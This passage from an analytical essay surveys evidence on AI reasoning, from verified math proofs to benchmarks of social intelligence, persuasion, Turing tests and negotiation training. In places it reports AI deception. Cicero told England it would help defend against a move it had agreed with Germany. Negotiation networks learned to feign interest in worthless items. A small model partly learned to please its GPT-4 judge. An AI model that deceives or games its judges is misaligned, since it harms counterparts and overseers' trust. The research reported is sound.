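Even this result raised a question of contamination. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems and kept drafts in OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Such data could have suggested an approach, but a model could hardly have memorised a finished proof from it.

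The company then released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, covering 372 groups of results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answered one of the problems, the success rate was about 9%. However, OpenAI has not published the list of failures, and several mathematicians suspect the model came up with some of the questions itself.

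OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one had a sign error that ruined its argument and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, assumptions or citations.

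Most of the results still lack the strongest kind of check, which is a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. By the end of November about 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but some of the unverified proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A few wrong proofs would hardly weaken the case that the model can reason, because hundreds of others would remain, but it would be premature to count all 372 groups as solved.

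Later in October OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. They do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI has not released. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, notes that the proof extends techniques from the 1980s and thinks that ten people as good as their inventor could have finished it by the 1990s. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, has no similar techniques to build on, and he guesses that a solution is far off.

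### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and it determines how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a simple estimate. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after making four checks:

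- Experts had examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was identical to that statement.
- Several proof checkers, some by outside programmers in other languages, accepted every step.

The result is now about as certain as any new theorem can be, although the Clay Institute's rules require at least two years after publication before it considers a prize. The proof came far earlier than expected. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that any further Clay problem would be solved by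 the end of the year.

Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports that, by his account, Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps that he had not yet mastered. The Riemann proof shows how far a model can go when an expert picks the direction, but OpenAI's October manuscripts are better evidence of what a model can do with little guidance.

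Together these results refute the claim that language models only retrieve solutions or make small changes to them, since nobody had a verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to retrieve. If the proof still counts as interpolation between known examples because the definitions and techniques were all in the training data, as a defender of Marcus could argue, then most human mathematics would be interpolation too. A limit that allows such a proof would be no reason to expect models to plateau below human reasoning. The results also contradict the Apple papers' suggestion that models can't sustain long chains of exact steps, at least when a checker catches the mistakes.

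The sceptics' case still rests on that condition. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that current reasoning models can automate a field when the underlying network knows enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on what is correct. Lean provides such feedback. A model can propose thousands of arguments and Lean will reject the bad ones, so a small chance of success on each try is enough, as it is with pass@k. The games fit the description less well. Each has a definite end, but Astra had to work out the goal from the game itself. Setting a goal is harder in a world with no winning screen, because nothing confirms that the goal was the right one.

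Understanding AI therefore considers it possible that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Correct proofs that few people can read

A good proof should be true and should also help other mathematicians understand why. Lean can check only whether it is true, so the same manuscripts can be used to compare performance on correctness with performance on explanation.

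In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and its Lean code describe different arguments. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

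Readers of the October manuscripts disagree more. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten in Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

The sceptics' first premise predicts this contrast between correctness and clarity, since a program can score correctness but only readers can judge clarity. But OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, so it may not have put much effort into making them readable. Mathematicians could test this by asking the same model to rewrite a verified proof for specialists and seeing whether they can use the idea on a new problem. That would take weeks per proof, whereas OpenAI's system formalised and verified the Navier–Stokes result in 17 hours.

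## Understanding other people's minds

A mathematician explaining a proof has to work out what readers already know. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what other people know, want or believe, including their false beliefs. Emotion recognition is the related ability to tell what people feel from their faces, voices or words. Understanding social norms means knowing how a group expects its members to behave. As *Cultural Compass* (2026) points out, the word "norm" can also refer to how people behave on average, which isn't always what they expect of one another. For example, most people in an office may gossip even though they agree that they shouldn't.

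Acting well among people takes more than understanding them. A con artist may understand his victims perfectly, and a shy person may see that a colleague is upset without knowing what to say. This difference matters for the sceptics' third premise, that social intelligence consists largely of tasks with no score. Researchers can score many questions about what someone believes or feels because nearly everyone agrees on the answers, but they would find it much harder to score what someone says to an upset colleague.

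### A bag of popcorn

In a typical false-belief story, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn, but the label says "chocolate", and she can't see inside. To say what Sam thinks is in the bag, a reader has to separate what is really there from what she has had a chance to learn. Children usually start to do this at about four. Younger children tend to answer "popcorn", because that is what they know is there.

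In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of a set of such tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds do. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models without anyone training them for it. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, soon replied by making small changes to the stories. In one version, the bag is transparent plastic. Sam can see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't mislead her, but GPT-3.5 still predicted she would think the bag was full of chocolate. It made similar mistakes when Sam couldn't read the label and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

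GPT-3.5 had apparently learned that characters in these stories believe the label, much as chatbots gave the usual answer to the altered riddle about the surgeon. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. In Kosinski's 2024 revision of his paper, a model solved a task only if it answered correctly on both the false-belief story and control versions in which the character knows the truth. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of these tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds.

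Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and hints but badly on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. For example, a guest might call her friend's curtains horrible, not knowing that the friend has just bought them. GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't give enough information to tell whether the guest knew. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 usually got the answer right, so it could make the inference but had avoided committing to it.

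This dispute is of limited use for judging today's models. The transparent-bag test has been public since 2023, so a model that passes it now may have learned the answer from Ullman's paper. False-belief questions are also easy to turn into training tasks. A program can generate any number of stories in which objects move while some characters are out of the room, record who saw what, and mark the answers. A high score on such stories would fit Kosinski's claim and the sceptics' first premise, that current methods improve what people can score, equally well.

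### From beliefs to behaviour

Knowing what someone believes is useful mainly for predicting what they will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, tests separately whether a model can infer what a person knows and whether it can predict what that person will do. In one of its 1,147 short stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable.

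GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the questions about knowledge correctly, but only 49.5% of those about behaviour and 15.3% of those about reasonableness. Guessing would get about half of the reasonableness questions right, so GPT-4o was making a consistent mistake. It judged Mary's behaviour unreasonable because of mould that only the reader knew about. This resembles the young child's mistake with the popcorn, although GPT-4o answered correctly when asked directly what Mary knew. When it was prompted to think first about what the character knew, its scores rose to 93.5% on behaviour and 94.7% on reasonableness.

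GPT-4o therefore had the knowledge it needed but often didn't use it. Reasoning models should do better, and without the special prompt o1-preview scored about 84% on predicting behaviour and 60% on judging whether behaviour was reasonable. There seem to be no published SimpleToM scores for the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap has closed.

A newer paper, *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also tests understanding separately from action, but in open-ended scenes. In it, 15 models played characters in scenarios drawn from a set of 5,702. In one scene, two former colleagues meet at a café. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie's department is losing staff and he has worked three weekends in a row. The model playing Alex first writes what Alex thinks, including what Jamie may be feeling, and then what Alex says or does.

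Trained annotators compared pairs of models on the same scene and judged the thoughts and the behaviour separately, casting 17,676 votes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first, with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 close behind. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are held back by how they act rather than what they understand. Their main evidence is that six of the ten most common themes in the annotators' written comments were about behaviour, and most comments on these themes were negative.

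This evidence is weak. Comments on how the models interpreted mental states were also mostly negative, and annotators may have more to say about a reply than about the thoughts behind it. The ratings can't settle the question because they compare models only with one another, and the model rated best for behaviour could still behave worse than most people would.

Wang and colleagues also describe social intelligence as largely unrelated to problem-solving, because some models with similar results in science and programming had very different social ratings. This would support the second premise, that skill doesn't extend far beyond the scored tasks. But the smallest models had the lowest social ratings, and they usually come last in mathematics too, so the two abilities are probably more closely related than Wang and colleagues suggest. More interestingly, the rankings for conflict, friendship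 and romance were each fairly stable but differed from one another, so a model that handles an argument well may be no better than its rivals at comforting a friend.

The test of automatic judges matters more for training. On 152 comparisons, individual human annotators agreed with the experts' verdict 84% of the time, and four recent models only 43% to 45%. Judges had four choices (prefer either reply, call both good or call both poor), so random guessing would agree about 25% of the time. A developer who used these models to reward social behaviour would often reward the wrong behaviour. Human judges are expensive, though. The project spent $132,400 on its annotators, or about $7.50 a vote. At that price, the 80,000 checks in the earlier example of a training run would cost about $600,000.

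### Emotional intelligence and tact

Models do very well on written tests of emotional intelligence. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six chatbots five tests that psychologists use with people. The questions describe a situation and ask what someone is probably feeling or how best to respond. The chatbots averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

*NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covered more of social life with 137 written items set in Chinese contexts. Each item describes a situation and three possible responses, and an answer is correct only if it ranks the responses in the same order as the experts did. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 75.1%, and 14 educated adults averaged 70.4%.

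| Ability | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Using emotional information | 95.6% | 82.7% |
| Social responsibility | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Inferring unspoken thoughts and needs | 80.6% | 81.5% |
| Managing relationships | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Moral and ethical judgement | 71.7% | 73.2% |
| Sociocultural knowledge | 67.2% | 71.4% |
| Communication | 42.8% | 51.8% |

These are seven of the test's eleven areas. Of all eleven, people were clearly ahead only in communication. Each area has about a dozen items, and the statistical analysis treats three runs of each model as separate models, so the differences are less certain than the paper suggests. Results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.7 got all of the few items about conversations with several turns right, while Qwen3.6-Plus got none. The two best models overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were the worst two at communication.

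One communication item was about how to behave at a first meeting. Models and people agreed on the best response but differed on another, which was to bow at 180 degrees. Ten of the 14 people ranked this last, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 always ranked it second. GPT-5.5 explained that the bow was polite. A participant saw it as absurd, and a person bowing that far would indeed be folded in half. The models seem to have recognised that bowing shows respect without taking into account what this bow would look like.

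The people in this test disagreed with the experts on nearly 30% of items, and the experts may not always have been right. A model could outscore ordinary people by giving the answers psychologists prefer, which are common in textbooks and advice columns.

Models might also do well because the items are familiar. Qi and colleagues adapted all 12 of the emotion items, and 10 of the 12 about unspoken thoughts, from existing material. If familiarity explained the models' success, their lead over people should shrink on newly written items, but it shrinks only slightly. In the five areas with at least ten adapted items, models led by an average of 7.7 points. In the two areas where nine of the 12 items were new, learning by observation and learning from feedback, they led by 6.8 points. This comparison is crude because the areas test different abilities, but it provides little evidence that the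 models succeeded by remembering the original tests.

### Noticing what matters

Models have much less to work out about people in a written story, because the writer has already chosen the details that matter. The writer mentions that Sam can't see into the bag, for example, and leaves out hundreds of irrelevant details. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can pick out the relevant details for themselves. The team, from the data company Scale AI and its partner Elorian, wrote 522 questions about photographs and silent videos, such as who in a room is paying the least attention to the meeting.

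Twenty people got 93.1% of the questions right, and GPT-6 Astra, at maximum reasoning effort, got 53.6%. Scale Labs has since listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, but the difference is too small to show that it is better than Astra. On the 110 social questions, which cover both theory of mind and social norms, people scored 89.1% and Astra scored 46.1%. These questions were the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models.

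People score high partly because reviewers kept a question only if they all agreed on the answer. Only 15% of the questions passed review, though many failed for other reasons. In ordinary life, observers often disagree about what someone is feeling. Guo and colleagues interpret the theory-of-mind results as agreement with annotators rather than the truth about the people in the pictures. Still, a model that understood people as well as the annotators did should have agreed with them far more often.

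The researchers sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, such as misjudging which way someone was facing, 41% to missing or misreading something the scene only implied, and just 5% to drawing the wrong conclusion from the right facts. These totals include questions like whether a car would fit between two others. On theory of mind questions, at least 74% of the errors came from missing or misreading what the scene implied, rather than from perception. The models missed the decisive cue in 39% of the errors, misread an intention, feeling or relationship in 23%, and misread a movement or sequence of events in 12%.

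The labels are rough, though, because Claude Opus 5 assigned them by comparing each answer with the reference answer, without access to the picture or video. It couldn't tell whether a model had missed a cue or had detected it and treated it as unimportant. For example, one question was why a man in green wasn't crossing the road when nothing was blocking him. GPT-6 Sol answered that he was accompanying the parade, but he had stopped to take a picture of the marching band and was holding up a phone or camera. The model may have failed to detect what was in his hands, or it may have detected it and failed to connect it with why he had stopped.

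Whether such a mistake counts against a model's social understanding depends on what one wants to know. A blind person would miss the same cue and may understand other people very well, so poor vision is not evidence that a model can't represent beliefs and intentions. But choosing which visible details to pay attention to is part of understanding people. Someone who can explain jealousy but never notices it in their friends will often upset them. For a robot that has to work alongside people, the low scores are a serious weakness whether they come from poor vision or poor social understanding.

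Some of the problem seems to come from how models look at images. When the models ran inside programming agents that let them crop and enlarge images, their combined score on a subset of the theory-of-mind questions rose from 32.4% to 48.5%. The networks were the same, so they must already have had some of the social knowledge they needed. However, the agents also did more reasoning, which may explain part of the gain, and more than half of the answers were still wrong.

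*Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026) tested how well people and models could anticipate people's interactions with a robot. In one condition, both were given only body poses. Four people averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and they outperformed every model trained on the poses. Poor image recognition can't explain that gap, because the models weren't given images. But four people is a very small sample, and the results for models trained on poses don't show how a leading language model would do with the same information.

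### Learning norms from examples

Tests of social norms are the hardest to keep from resembling training text, because people have written so much about how to behave. A model that advises against asking a new colleague's salary may be repeating an advice column. But people also learn norms from examples rather than working them out from first principles. A child who asks a visitor how much he earns and sees her parents wince learns not to ask again.

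This is a good reply about norms, since most of the skill is remembering what is acceptable and applying it to similar cases. It works less well for false beliefs, because what Sam thinks is in the bag depends on what she herself has seen. A model that has only memorized what usually happens will be wrong whenever her situation is unusual.

But the reply succeeds only if a model's examples are also representative. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) found signs that they are not. Their dataset, NormReact, contains 450 everyday violations of social norms, such as wearing a friend's underwear. The researchers asked 871 people in the United States how the offender and any observers would feel, and what the observers would and should do. Each person rated three violations. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions.

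When asked how observers would react to an offender, people chose "do nothing" 22% of the time if the offender was a close friend or family member, 38% for acquaintances and colleagues, and 60% for strangers. All six models overestimated how often observers would punish the offender, especially through gossip or verbal confrontation. The three proprietary models and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS did match people in predicting inaction more often for strangers. When asked what observers should do, the models shifted from gossip towards confrontation, whereas people still preferred restraint.

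The models also predicted less often than people did that the offender's close friends and family would feel shame or guilt themselves. This reaction appeared in about 19% of people's responses and roughly 4% to 11% of the models'. An adviser that predicts only condemnation would miss, for example, that a woman whose brother insults a waiter may be too embarrassed to be angry, and may apologise to the waiter instead of confronting her brother.

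Rai and colleagues suggest that training text contains too much moral outrage and too little everyday restraint. This is plausible because people rarely find restraint worth writing about. Someone who watches a stranger jump a queue and says nothing probably won't post about it, while an argument in the queue makes a good story. People learn how often nobody objects by standing in queues themselves, but a language model learns mostly from the stories people write.

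The human answers are also expectations rather than records of what observers did. People tend to overestimate how often others enforce norms, so the models may be even further from real behaviour than the comparison suggests. The study also tested only whether the models expect punishment, not whether they would treat an offender harshly themselves.

Rai and colleagues also suggest that the bias may come from later training, which rewards models for clear moral judgements and for openly condemning bad behaviour. They tested only models that had already had this training, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right. Comparing the same models before and after the training would help. If the bias comes from later training, developers could reduce it by changing what they reward. If it is already there after pre-training, more text of the same kind is unlikely to fix it, and developers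 would need records of ordinary behaviour that people rarely write about.

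## Acting among other people

Many social acts have measurable results. A negotiator gets a price, a fundraiser gets donations, and an impostor either fools people or doesn't. Being a good friend or colleague has no such result. Nobody can measure how much better a friend someone was this year than last, and two people may disagree about whether a third is good to work with. The sceptics' third premise, that social intelligence consists largely of tasks with no score, is therefore much weaker for contests than for relationships, and researchers have mostly tested contests.

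### Diplomacy and role play

Cicero, which Meta's researchers described in *Science* in 2022, was the first program to do well against people at Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Each turn they talk in private, write down their moves and reveal them all at once. Promises aren't binding, but players seldom win without help from others.

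Cicero joined a language model to a planning program. Each turn went roughly like this:

1. A network predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far.
2. The planner looked for moves that would do well against those predictions, with a penalty for moves that human players would be unlikely to make.
3. The language model received the planned moves, both Cicero's own and the ones it wanted from the person it was talking to, and wrote a message to fit them.
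4. Other networks threw out messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave too much away.

The penalty in the second step kept Cicero close to a network that imitated human players, much as a similar penalty keeps a chatbot close to its reference model during training. Cicero needed it because, in a game with allies, copies of a program trained by self-play may settle on conventions that work among themselves but that no person would expect. The program then can't cooperate with people. Go players have no allies, so AlphaGo Zero never had this problem.

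Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its 82 human opponents. That result doesn't show how much talking helped. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), people played about two dozen further games with Cicero. It usually won, but mainly through better tactics, and it was weak at persuasion. Betrayal can also help a player win. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then told England it would help defend against any such move.

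Most encounters have no winner. SOTOPIA, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts two characters in a scene and gives each a private goal. Models usually play both characters. A judge, often GPT-4, reads the conversation and grades each character on seven things: reaching the goal, being believable, learning something, keeping secrets, maintaining the relationship, following social rules and gaining materially. A character who gets to borrow a friend's car by threatening to reveal an affair might score 9 out of 10 for the goal but −4 for the relationship, on a scale from −5 to 5.

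SOTOPIA measures more than a game result does, but its relationship score is only the judge's guess at how a fictional friend would feel. In the hardest scenes, GPT-4 reached its goals less often than people did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models that do well on written tests of social reasoning don't necessarily succeed in SOTOPIA. A finished conversation may also lack the situation the judge needs to assess. If nobody is rude, for example, the judge can't tell how the model would respond to rudeness. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) therefore proposes making the judge a participant who creates such situations.

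### Bringing about beliefs and reading them

Even false-belief stories can be turned into tasks in which a model acts and is scored exactly. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to bring about beliefs instead of inferring them. The model can send characters in and out of rooms and move objects, while a program tracks who has seen what. For example, to make Olivia wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, the model can let her see it there, send her out and then move it. Harder tasks involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, or up to three goals at once.

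GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks. It was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants, who used a mouse on a visual version. Its success rate varied more than theirs across settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, even though the underlying tasks were the same. The characters watch passively and never wonder why someone has sent them out of the room. The score therefore measures how well a participant keeps track of who knows what, but doesn't account for the suspicion that such behaviour would cause in real life.

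Researchers can also test models on real persuasion. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it. In *PERSO*, Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026) took 200 discussions and asked models to pick which of two replies had earned the delta and to predict the poster's belief, emotion and intent. The best model was slightly better than the best person at picking the reply, but the best person was better at predicting the poster's state of mind.

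The human comparison is very weak. Three computer science students judged 20 pairs of replies each and got 75%, 65% and 40% right, so one answer changed a score by five percentage points. The successful replies were on average 56% longer than the unsuccessful ones, and a model could probably beat chance by choosing the longer reply. Picking the better reply is also a different skill from writing one, although Zamani and colleagues treat the picking task as a test of social behaviour.

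Models that negotiate fluently may still infer little about what the other side wants. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind or Message?* with 160 simulated negotiations over five issues. Each side had a private table of points for every possible outcome, so the researchers could calculate the value of every deal. On one issue both sides wanted the same thing and only had to notice that they agreed, as when an employer and a job candidate both prefer an early start date.

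The models agreed on a deal 96.2% of the time, but only 0.7% of the deals were efficient, meaning that no other deal would have been better for one side without being worse for the other. In 76.6% of deals, the models missed the best outcome on the issue where they wanted the same thing. Deals drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides would do about as well on both measures, although the models' deals wasted slightly less of the total value.

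Li and colleagues then asked models to read the finished transcripts and name a negotiator's top priority. The negotiators themselves had identified their partner's priority 51.2% of the time, when guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The outside readers were right 66.6% of the time when their own points table matched that of the negotiator they were assessing, but only 51.6% when it was reversed. The transcripts were identical, so the difference must come from readers attributing their own preferences to the negotiator. Since the models still beat chance, their apparent theory of mind was partly real and partly projection. People also tend to assume conflict where interests agree, but the experiment had no human group, so it can't show whether these models were worse than people.

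### Persuading strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence that AI can beat skilled people at a social task. It reports 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved their ratings, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

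| Persuader | Experience or preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research and 7 of practice | 9.7 |
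| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the proposals they expected to argue best. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Still, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

Much of the AI's lead came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly that length and delay, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell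 when a persuader's claims were false.

Even when slowed down, the AI tied with coached champions, whose skill is more than fast typing. A sceptic can fairly object that the test rewards typing speed more than insight into people, but if current methods couldn't produce persuasive conversation at all, limiting the AI's words should have left it far behind.

In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for this charity for years, but the text format may have suited them poorly. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic.

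Most of the change in opinions didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The immediate score doesn't measure whether the effect lasts or whether people would want to talk to the persuader again. A friend's advice may also work quite differently from a stranger's.

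### Passing for human

A program passes the Turing test if people take it for a human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes a two-person version in which participants talked to one partner for five minutes. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, and real people only 67% of the time. Their reasons had more to do with style and emotional tone than with signs of intelligence.

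Jones and Bergen later used Turing's three-person version, in which a judge talks to a person and a program at the same time and has to pick the person. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the results in May 2026. Bradley (2026) reports in *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. Both models had instructions to act like a young, introverted person who spends a lot of time online. Without that persona, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة تختبر قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على تقليد البشر في المحادثة*.

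Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which means it was not a perfect imitation, since they would have picked each partner half the time if they couldn't tell them apart. They could distinguish the two to some extent but drew the wrong conclusion, presumably because GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than the actual person did. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) quotes a judge who was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 was human because of its "human vibes". ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, got 23%, slightly more than GPT-4o's 21%. GPT-4o is a far better conversationalist, but it had no persona, and sounding like a helpful assistant is a disadvantage in this test.

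Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger comparison in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans and AI*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October. They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests in which 1,916 people and 10 AI judges tried to tell the human responses from the AI ones. Only one of the six tasks was conversation. The others were image captioning, word association, estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where people look.

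The "narrowing gap" in the title therefore mostly concerns whether AI responses look human, which they can without any social skill. In an early version of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* by Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), simple AI judges identified machine responses better than people did. So a system can fool people even when its responses differ measurably from human ones. A system can also do better on the test by imitating human faults, which is of little use in an adviser or a colleague.

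### Training on the outcome of a conversation

If a social task has a measurable outcome, developers can use that outcome as a reward. Sutskever expected self-play to be good for negotiation, and researchers have tried it for years. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained networks to negotiate over books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each side. When both sides kept learning, their messages drifted from normal English, so the researchers kept one side fixed. Some of the networks learned to feign interest in a worthless item so that they could later concede it.

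Language models start with much better English. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao and colleagues (2024) had models practise a version of the same game with copies of themselves. The practice improved their results with people too, in both cooperative and competitive versions. This is a success for self-play, although the game's points still define what counts as a good conversation.

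Open-ended conversation is harder because the reward comes from a judge. The 2024 SOTOPIA-π experiment trained a small model on role-played conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. GPT-4 then rated the small model as highly as itself at achieving social goals. Human raters saw less improvement, as one would expect if the model had partly learned to produce what GPT-4 rates highly.

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft returned to outcomes that a program can calculate. They argue that the habits that make an assistant pleasant also make it a poor representative. Leading models may reveal a client's private information without being asked, and often give in at the first sign of resistance. Their method, SocialRL, rewards a model for how much value it secures for its client. They applied it to a model with 4 billion weights in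 six settings, including haggling over second-hand goods, a job interview and arranging a meeting.

After training, the small model matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-5 family on new scenarios in each setting. As the buyer, it opened below its target price 78% of the time, compared with 3% before training. A buyer who hopes to pay £80, for example, might offer £60 first to leave room to negotiate. A single model trained for all six settings averaged 0.627, against 0.625 for GPT-4.1, 0.619 for GPT-5.1 and 0.613 for GPT-5.2.

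The scores for the large models bear on the second premise, that skill gained on scored tasks does not extend far beyond them. GPT-5.2 is far better than GPT-4.1 at mathematics and programming, but it negotiates no better here. This is only suggestive, because its training as an agreeable assistant may hide an improvement in the underlying skill. Transfer between the six settings was also uneven. Training in one setting helped in others with a similar structure, and training in a broad negotiation over several issues helped in nearly all of them. Training in the games with an unusual structure did not help in any other setting.

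Hua and colleagues also trained the model to write down what its partner wanted and what the partner would do next. Only accuracy at predicting the next action was correlated with better deals. A negotiator may need to know only that the seller will accept £70, but a friend would need to know that she is selling because of a divorce.

### Advice about people the model has never met

Researchers at Google found a way to pose everyday social questions that have definite answers. For *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had language models act out scenes in which one character has a hidden motive. For instance, a new colleague called Caleb might be truly supportive or trying to take someone's job. A simulated user then describes the events to an AI assistant, which has to say which motive is more likely. The researchers know the answer because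 they assigned the motive. They used these answers only to test models, but a developer could also use them as a reward in training.

Human raters who read the full events identified the motive in 97% of cases, so the characters' behaviour did reflect it. Given only the user's first message, people were right in 88% of cases and the best of 12 models in 81%. This comparison favours people because each human answer was the majority vote of ten raters. If ten people are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 85% of the time. So a typical individual may do no better than the best model.

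Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash made almost no mistakes when they read the events themselves. They did much worse with the user's account, partly because it left things out and partly because of how the user told it. When the researchers nudged the simulated user towards the wrong interpretation, the models' scores fell by 7.7 points on average and the human majority's by 3.6. In one case, the user found Caleb's eagerness to learn and his praise suspicious. Grok 4.5 called his behaviour "a classic ingratiation tactic" and treated the user's unease as evidence.

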